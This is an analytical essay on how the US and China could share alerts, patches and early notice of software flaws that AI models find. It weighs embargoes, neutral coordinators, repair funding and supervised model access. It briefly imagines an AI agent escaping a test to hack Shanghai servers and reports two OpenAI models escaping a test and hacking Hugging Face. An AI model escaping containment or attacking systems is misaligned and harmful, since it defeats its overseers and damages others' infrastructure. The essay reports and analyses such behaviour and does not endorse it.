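The presidents are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected them to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, and did not mention the incident channel as a topic.

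### Alerts, monitoring, tests and fixes

Officials and journalists use words such as "safety" and "cooperation" for several different activities, and the two governments have made more progress on some than on others.

| Activity | What one side would do for the other | Public position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an AI incident | Say that a model has done something dangerous | Both governments agreed to set up a channel |
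| Monitoring AI-directed attacks | Share traces of attacks that AI agents carry out | Absent from the September texts, though Xi spoke of jointly preventing misuse |
| Exchanging testing methods | Explain how it checks models before release | Bessent expected it to happen |
| Remediation | Report a flaw, help to patch it or help to get the patch installed | Neither government has promised it |

A warning could occasionally lead to a fix. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into servers in Shanghai through the certificate flaw. The Americans would have a strong reason to name the flaw, because an alert without it would be of little use to the Chinese. They would also lose less by naming it, since it would already be in use against China and investigators there might soon identify it. The library's maintainers would still need to hear about it. An incident channel could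 therefore provide early notice of a flaw, although nobody had planned for this and it would happen only after an attack.

Monitoring would produce indicators like those that national CERTs already exchange. These indicators help a network's owner block one attacker, but other attackers can still exploit the flaw.

Chinese engineers cannot tell what American models can find, and exchanging testing methods might ease that problem. If both countries ran the same test of flaw-finding and published honest scores, each would have a better idea of what the other's searches should find. But a score would not show what a model had actually found in the encryption library. Each side also has a reason not to share its hardest tests, because a good test of hacking skill is also useful for training a model to hack.

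Neither of the September texts mentions fixing vulnerabilities, and neither do China's statement of 19 May or the published reports of Bessent's November speech. The closest thing to a proposal around the September summit came from OpenAI, which called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing "emerging vulnerabilities and threats", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Neither government adopted the idea in its summit text. Either could keep every promise it made in September without reporting the flaws it knows of in the other's power grid.

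### What pulls the other way

The US Commerce Department announced its limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. As Chinese commentators had predicted before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), Washington tightened its controls despite the talks. The commentators also argued that new curbs would only push Chinese firms to build their own supply. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, but he thought Chinese technology was probably many years behind.

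Both governments have also considered restricting the models themselves. Quartz (2026) reported that Washington was looking at limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities discussed curbs on foreign access to the best Chinese ones. In the interview in which he praised the military understanding, Treasury Secretary Bessent also warned of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. His complaint has some basis, since attackers do use open models. But Chinese defenders rely on the same models, and an American policy that treats them mainly as weapons leaves little room for the two countries to use them together to search for vulnerabilities.

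The United States and China can agree to share patches without writing rules for other countries, so Trump's opposition to global AI rules is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", but in the same post Kratsios said the United States was committed to dialogue. China has preferred to make AI rules through the UN since at least 2024, but Washington would be much less likely to accept a UN scheme.

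China's main complaint is exclusion. After the Beijing summit, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation but warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should report flaws to a country whose leading AI company bars Chinese power companies from its best tool for finding them. American negotiators could point to Kratsios's memo on stolen AI and reply that they cannot give China access to the tool.

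## Which forms of joint fixing could work between rivals?

Neither government has offered to report flaws to the other, so most ideas for cooperation come from analysts. They usually want the two countries to compare safety tests or warn each other when a model misbehaves, and few mention software flaws. Their arguments about trust and bargaining still apply, because a state takes a bigger risk by reporting a flaw than by explaining how it tests a model.

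### What the analysts want

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), proposes the most modest plan. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks, including models that help hackers. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which Biden and Xi each affirmed human control for their own reasons and negotiated only when and how to announce it. They say the Geneva talks went badly partly because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Under this plan, engineers could compare ways of sorting thousands of AI-written bug reports without revealing any flaws, but they would not fix flaws together.

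Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two exchange what they learn. Sheehan would share a technique with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. A patch easily passes that test, but the details of an unpatched flaw fail it because attackers can do more with them than most defenders can until a fix is out.

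Sheehan also argues that the talks don't require trust. American officials can't verify a Chinese claim to take some risk "very seriously", but they can usually tell from a long technical conversation whether the Chinese side has thought about it. This is a reasonable way to judge competence, but it reveals little about honesty, because an agency that hides a flaw may understand it well.

MacCarthy and Schonander quote two people who want more. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and other dangers. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead, and says this would not "preclude co-operation with China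 on AI safety". Beijing may disagree with him on that point. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, comes closest to proposing joint remediation. Xiao lists "AI vulnerability notification" among the subjects on which the two governments should improve communication. The phrase could refer to flaws that AI has found in ordinary software, or to flaws in AI products, such as the backdoor that China's National Vulnerability Database said it had found in Claude. Xiao doesn't say which, or whether the notice would come before the patch. Apart from OpenAI's call for secure channels, it is hard to find another proposal from the 2026 debate that mentions sharing vulnerabilities.

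In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". Two power companies that use the same encryption library literally share a risk, but Sun's examples are runaway models, biological weapons and deepfakes.

American proposals have similar gaps. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan suggests sharing examples of attempted misuse, such as criminals' prompts to a model. *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, The Wire China, 2026) proposes starting with open-weight models, because researchers in either country can download and test them without having to trust anyone's claims. Both sides can also read open-source code and inspect every patch, but neither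 can inspect the other's list of unreported flaws.

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) calls for an early-warning system instead of a hotline. Yang objects that the September channel is, by several accounts, an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng with no standing technical staff. Flaws in shared software are like a disease in that a warning is most useful before anyone is harmed. But a state that reports a flaw to a rival may suspect the rival of wanting to exploit it, while a laboratory that reports a new virus doesn't usually suspect the recipient of wanting to spread it.

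### Why sceptics expect attacks

Sceptics do suspect the recipient of this. The Next Web warns in *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* that powerful flaw-finding models are, or soon will be, available to adversaries "who have no interest in patching anything". Lohn told the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, that the AI companies' backlog of thousands of new vulnerabilities made them even more enticing targets for Chinese theft (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). A shared database would add another target.

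The best reply is that a rival running the same library does want it patched, at least at home. But such a rival might quietly patch its own power companies and attack everyone else's. This would be hard to keep secret for long, because hundreds of companies would receive the altered library and any of them could compare it with the public version. The secret might still last long enough for a spy agency that needs only two weeks.

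*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials who support talks also argue that these would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade doubtful senators, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Whoever reports a failure makes everyone safer but bears the burden alone, and may reveal the weakness to attackers. Zhang and Du still see room for narrow cooperation, because both countries want to contain AI-enabled incidents before they spread through shared software. How far the two states could cooperate depends on what they would exchange.

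### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | What a state reveals | How it could cheat | Would the cheating show? | Main legal obstacle | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open patches for all | Only what is in the patch | Keep other flaws secret | No | None for public code; sanctions can block paid support | Immediate once a patch exists |
| Simultaneous notice | A contact, and perhaps its priorities | Send the notice late | Yes, from the time stamps | Almost none | Minutes |
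| Early notice for a short list of components | Unpatched flaws in those components | Attack during the embargo | Rarely with proof | China's ban on telling foreigners other than the maker | One to 14 days before the patch |
| Neutral coordinator | Unpatched flaws, to the coordinator | Pressure or hack the coordinator | Rarely | The same Chinese ban; US sanctions | Slower, because it adds a step |
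| Joint funding and AI audits | Which projects it cares about | Stop paying, or lean on an auditor | Missing money would; a leak might not | Chinese auditors may have to report to the ministry | Months |
| Supervised access to models | The defender's code and the model's abilities | Submit someone else's code, or keep a copy of the results | Logs would show the first but not the second | Anthropic's terms; US export rules | Days, once both governments agree |

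### Patches and simultaneous notice

Open patches already work without an agreement, but the two governments could promise not to interfere with them. After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, the Linux Foundation (2019) explained that openly published software is not subject to US export rules, so even a sanctioned company can download a patch. Neither government would give up much by promising to preserve this access and to exempt paid fixes for old versions from sanctions. Compliance would also be easy to check, because a company that could not get a fix would notice.

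Public patches help attackers more than they used to. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), Anthropic's security team found that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Suppose such a model cuts the attacker's time in the encryption-library example from three days to six hours.

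Equal notice helps both companies equally only if each has someone awake who is allowed to install the update. The maintainers release the patch at 14:00 UTC on 30 March, and both national CERTs receive the notice in the same minute, when it is 10 a.m. in Ohio and 10 p.m. in Jiangsu. By the time the exploit works, the Ohio engineers have had most of a working day to update the control-room servers, while the Jiangsu engineers have been asleep for much of that time. If the maintainers had released the patch 12 hours earlier, the Ohio engineers would have been the ones asleep.

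This is fairly easy to solve. The maintainers had announced the release date a week before, so both CERTs, without knowing anything about the flaw, could have told power companies to have staff on duty that night. Maintainers of other shared components could also announce the dates of serious security releases in advance.

The arrangement fails at the substations. The notice names the library, but neither company may know that its gateways contain it, and the gateways' maker won't have new firmware for another 51 days. A list of each product's components, known as a software bill of materials, would solve the first problem but not the firmware delay. IBM's Lightwell service supplies such lists with the software it distributes, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The notice would be much more useful if it also listed the 40 products that contain the library, and this would reveal little once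 the patch is out.

Anyone can read the advisory on the internet, so the best reason for simultaneous notice to governments is that it gives them practice. Two CERTs that exchange a routine notice every week will quickly find out if a phone number is wrong or nobody answers at night. By contrast, the cyber link between Washington and Moscow went unused for more than three years, according to the American account.

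### Early notice, and a Chinese Linux

Volunteers have already had to decide whether to give a Chinese group early notice of flaws. In 2023 openEuler, a version of Linux that Huawei started, applied to join linux-distros, a private mailing list where makers of operating systems learn of flaws before patches are public. Solar Designer (2023), summing up the discussion for the list's hosts in *linux-distros membership application of openEuler*, wrote that the application almost met all nine membership criteria and that opinion was split, with two to four people on each side.

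Some members feared that they would break US export law by writing to the list if it included openEuler, a Chinese member connected to Huawei. Solar Designer thought this fear was probably unjustified. US rules treat information as published if the sender intends to make it public, and the Linux Foundation relies on that rule for its own lists, which typically give about two weeks' notice. But Solar Designer still recommended against admitting openEuler at that point, because worried members, rightly or not, might stop using the list. Giving a rival early notice can therefore leave everyone with fewer reports, even if the rival behaves perfectly.

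Seletskiy (2023), another participant, raised a more serious objection about China's two-day reporting rule. If openEuler had to report a flaw by the second day of a 14-day embargo, the industry ministry could know about it for 12 days before the patch came out, and the Ministry of State Security might know too.

A shorter embargo would weaken that objection. Openwall prefers embargoes of less than seven days and considers one day a reasonable minimum. With one day's notice, the patch would be public before a Chinese company had to report to the ministry. This works only if the notice goes to companies, because a warning sent to CNCERT/CC reaches the state immediately.

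Suppose instead that Washington and Beijing put the encryption library on a short list of components, and the maintainers tell both CERTs about the certificate flaw on 16 March. The list reveals little, since everyone knows both countries use such libraries. But for the next two weeks, either government could attack the other's control-room servers, which have no patch. Neither CERT can safely tell its power company what is wrong, because even a hint could give the flaw away.

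The CERTs could use the time to warn the gateways' maker, which was not on the operating-system makers' list. If the maker still needed 51 days, the new firmware would be ready on 6 May instead of 20 May. Both companies would still install it on 12 September, when they have planned maintenance, so both sides would have accepted two weeks of extra danger without making the gateways safer. Early notice would help only if the companies also did the maintenance earlier, which they could do without telling a foreign government anything.

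If someone attacks the Ohio servers on 25 March, the United States will suspect China and have no good way to check. A single incident like this might end the arrangement.

Early notice makes more sense for flaws that attackers are already using, because defenders without a patch can switch off a feature or watch for an intrusion. A scheme limited to such flaws, like the EU's reporting rule, would also be easier for both intelligence services to accept. The recipient could still learn an attack technique from the report.

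### A coordinator that neither side owns

A neutral body could receive the reports and decide when to tell each government. FIRST, the obvious candidate, is a membership forum that isn't set up to manage thousands of flaws. It also has to follow American law. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019, and the company lost access to the forum's special interest groups and its automated platform for sharing malware information, as Fierce Network's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reported.

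Huawei has had trouble in Europe too. The directory of TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, shows that the company's product security team failed to win accreditation in 2020 and again in 2024, but gives no reasons. In an entry last updated in November 2025, the team was still outside FIRST but had been a full member of AfricaCERT/OIC-CERT since 2021. A coordinator tied to African or Islamic countries might find it easier to work with Huawei, though American software makers would also have to trust that coordinator.

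The CERT Coordination Center has the most experience and already runs the platform that researchers use to report flaws. But that platform also feeds Gold Eagle, an American clearinghouse, so Chinese officials would hardly regard the center as neutral. A CERT in a third country, such as Switzerland or Singapore, would avoid that problem, but it would still have its own government and intelligence service, and it would probably have far too few people for the work.

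American industry has built something similar for itself. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a joint response team for flaws in important open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and two European telecoms companies, Ericsson and Vodafone, but no Chinese company. Akrites will also act as "maintainer of last resort" for packages that nobody looks after. A Chinese company that depends on one of those packages would rely on a mostly American group to repair it.

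The Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source* objects to putting this much sensitive information under one country's jurisdiction. The foundation, a Brussels-based host of open-source projects, cites the June order that shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models and the near-collapse of the CVE programme in 2025, when its American funding almost ran out. It proposes linked centres in several places, multilateral control of embargoed flaws, and a binding promise that no government can cut off access to AI security tools. Its precedents are the treaty system for radio frequencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the rules on access to patented medicines.

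Radio-frequency coordination and nuclear inspection are weaker precedents than they look. A country's radios pick up the interference if a neighbour transmits on its frequency, and nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods, but a coordinator has no such way of finding a flaw that a state has decided to keep to itself. The Eclipse Foundation is right about the danger of a single point of control, but several linked centres would give spies more places to break into.

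Chinese law is also an obstacle, because it allows researchers in China to give unpublished details to a foreign maker but not to a foreign coordinator. The maintainers could perhaps name the coordinator as their official contact for reports, but it is unclear whether Chinese regulators would accept that.

A neutral body could do a smaller job with much less risk. It could send notices when patches are released, keep lists of affected products, and record who received what and when. It would hold no information about unpatched flaws, so there would be little to steal, and Beijing would not need to change its rules.

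### Paying for repairs

Governments could also pay for fixes without seeing the flaws. Each would put money into a fund, the maintainers would choose the auditors, and the auditors would report only to the maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* already works somewhat like this. Security researchers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws in projects such as curl, Python and pyca/cryptography (an encryption library for Python), and to help write and test patches.

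The fund would need to pay mainly for repairs, since maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws waiting and another search would add more. The Atlantic Council notes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies gave $12.5 million in March to help maintainers cope. Paying someone to check each report and supply a tested patch would shorten the queue.

The two states could pay for repairs separately, without a common fund. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to invest heavily in AI that repairs open-source code, to protect American infrastructure. China could do the same, and each would benefit from the other's patches. This applies Sheehan's parallel approach to software, and neither Congress nor Beijing would have to approve a joint programme. The two states would only have to avoid funding the same repairs, which they could largely do by publishing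 lists of the projects they fund.

Washington has reason to pay for a patch even if it also protects a power company in Jiangsu, because a power company in Ohio needs the same patch. The patch can't be published for only one of them, and withholding it would leave both exposed.

A harder objection is that a rival could use its funding to gain influence over the code. The Atlantic Council describes malicious packages that spread through open-source registries in September 2025 and June 2026 by targeting the accounts and systems that maintainers use to release software. An engineer paid by a foreign government could spread malicious code even more easily if allowed to publish releases. Maintainers should therefore keep control of releases and require independent review of every paid patch. A bad patch would at least be public, so AI models from both countries could examine it.

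Auditors can leak too, and an auditor in China might have to report findings to the ministry within two days. If the auditor delivers the flaw and a tested patch together, the maintainers could sometimes publish the patch before that deadline, but not when the flaw is complicated.

### Letting excluded defenders use the models

Chinese router makers probably have the most to gain from access to American models, because foreigners can't see their products' source code and patch it for them. In principle, a maker could take its firmware to a supervised site, perhaps in a third country. Staff there would run the model, log every search and give the results only to the maker.

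Either side could abuse this arrangement. The maker might bring an American competitor's code and leave with exploits for it, though the logs should show this. The American operator might keep a copy of the flaws and pass it to the NSA, which would leave no trace. The maker would also have to let foreigners examine its source code, and the ministry would receive the flaws within two days.

Political opposition would probably stop the plan first. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. They accept that access could be useful for defence. But they agree with Triolo that it is "politically radioactive" in Washington, and they want it left off the agenda. The site might also need a licence under the November rule if it used advanced American chips.

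Chinese defenders may not need the American models as much as this suggests, especially if Z.ai's model really finds flaws as well as Mythos. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open model helped with the defence (Sherman, 2026). Anyone can download such a model, so the defenders didn't have to ask Beijing and could use it more easily than a Chinese company can use Mythos.

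Researchers can also help the router makers without giving them access to an American model. A researcher in the United States can buy a Chinese router in a shop, study its firmware with the model and send the maker details of any flaws, which both countries' laws generally allow. The ministry would still get its report, but the households that own the router would have a chance of getting a patch.

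### Power grids and water systems

The flaws discussed so far are in code that both countries use. But much of what makes a power grid or waterworks easy to attack exists at only one site: a password that nobody changed, a remote connection that a contractor left open, or a pump controller that engineers wired to the office network years ago. Changing a password in Jiangsu does not protect Ohio, whereas a patch for the encryption library protects both.

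Asking for help with such problems is dangerous. Suppose the company in Jiangsu asks an American engineer how to protect its gateways until September. To give useful advice, the engineer needs to know the model and firmware version, how the gateways connect to the control room, which substations depend on them and why the company can't shut them down sooner. The answers would give the other side a list of targets and how long each will stay vulnerable. Even from a general question about one gateway model, the other side would learn that the model is in use.

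The United States would also have less reason to help. If the flaw exists only in Jiangsu and is fixed, the United States would lose a chance to exploit it and would be no safer. Some writers disagree because the two economies are so closely linked. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an argument that a cyberattack shutting down much of Chinese manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic. That is a good reason to help China defend against criminals, but in a war over Taiwan, one side might want to cause that damage, and military planners on both sides know this.

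Equipment makers are better placed to help than a rival government. The gateways' maker already knows what it sold to whom, and can send each customer instructions without telling either state about the other's network. Both governments could also publish general advice for all owners of the product, such as how to isolate a gateway until new firmware arrives. A utility could follow the instructions or the advice without describing its own weak points.

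Patch installation is harder to compare across borders. When Akrites launched, JPMorganChase's security chief wanted to measure success by the patches companies install, not those makers publish. That is the right measure for the two power companies. But if China announced in June that 60% of its substations still had the old firmware, it would be telling attackers that those substations were vulnerable. Each government could collect the figure privately and publish it after the patches are installed.

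Besides joint repair, Xiao suggests that the two governments could restrain their own operations by naming protected categories of infrastructure and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber operations they consider unacceptable. They could name water treatment as a protected category, for example, without revealing where any plant is or what runs in it. If both sides kept to the lists, secret flaws in those systems would be less useful to them, so they would give up less by reporting the flaws. The American account of Volt Typhoon shows the difficulty, because hackers can stay in a network for years without doing anything a negative list would clearly forbid, unless the list also bans the break-in itself.

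A request for help reveals less once an attack has begun, because at least one attacker has already found the target. A water company can give the other country the address the attack comes from and ask it to shut that address down, without describing the plant. But if the hackers work for the government that receives the request, they will learn that the company has noticed them.
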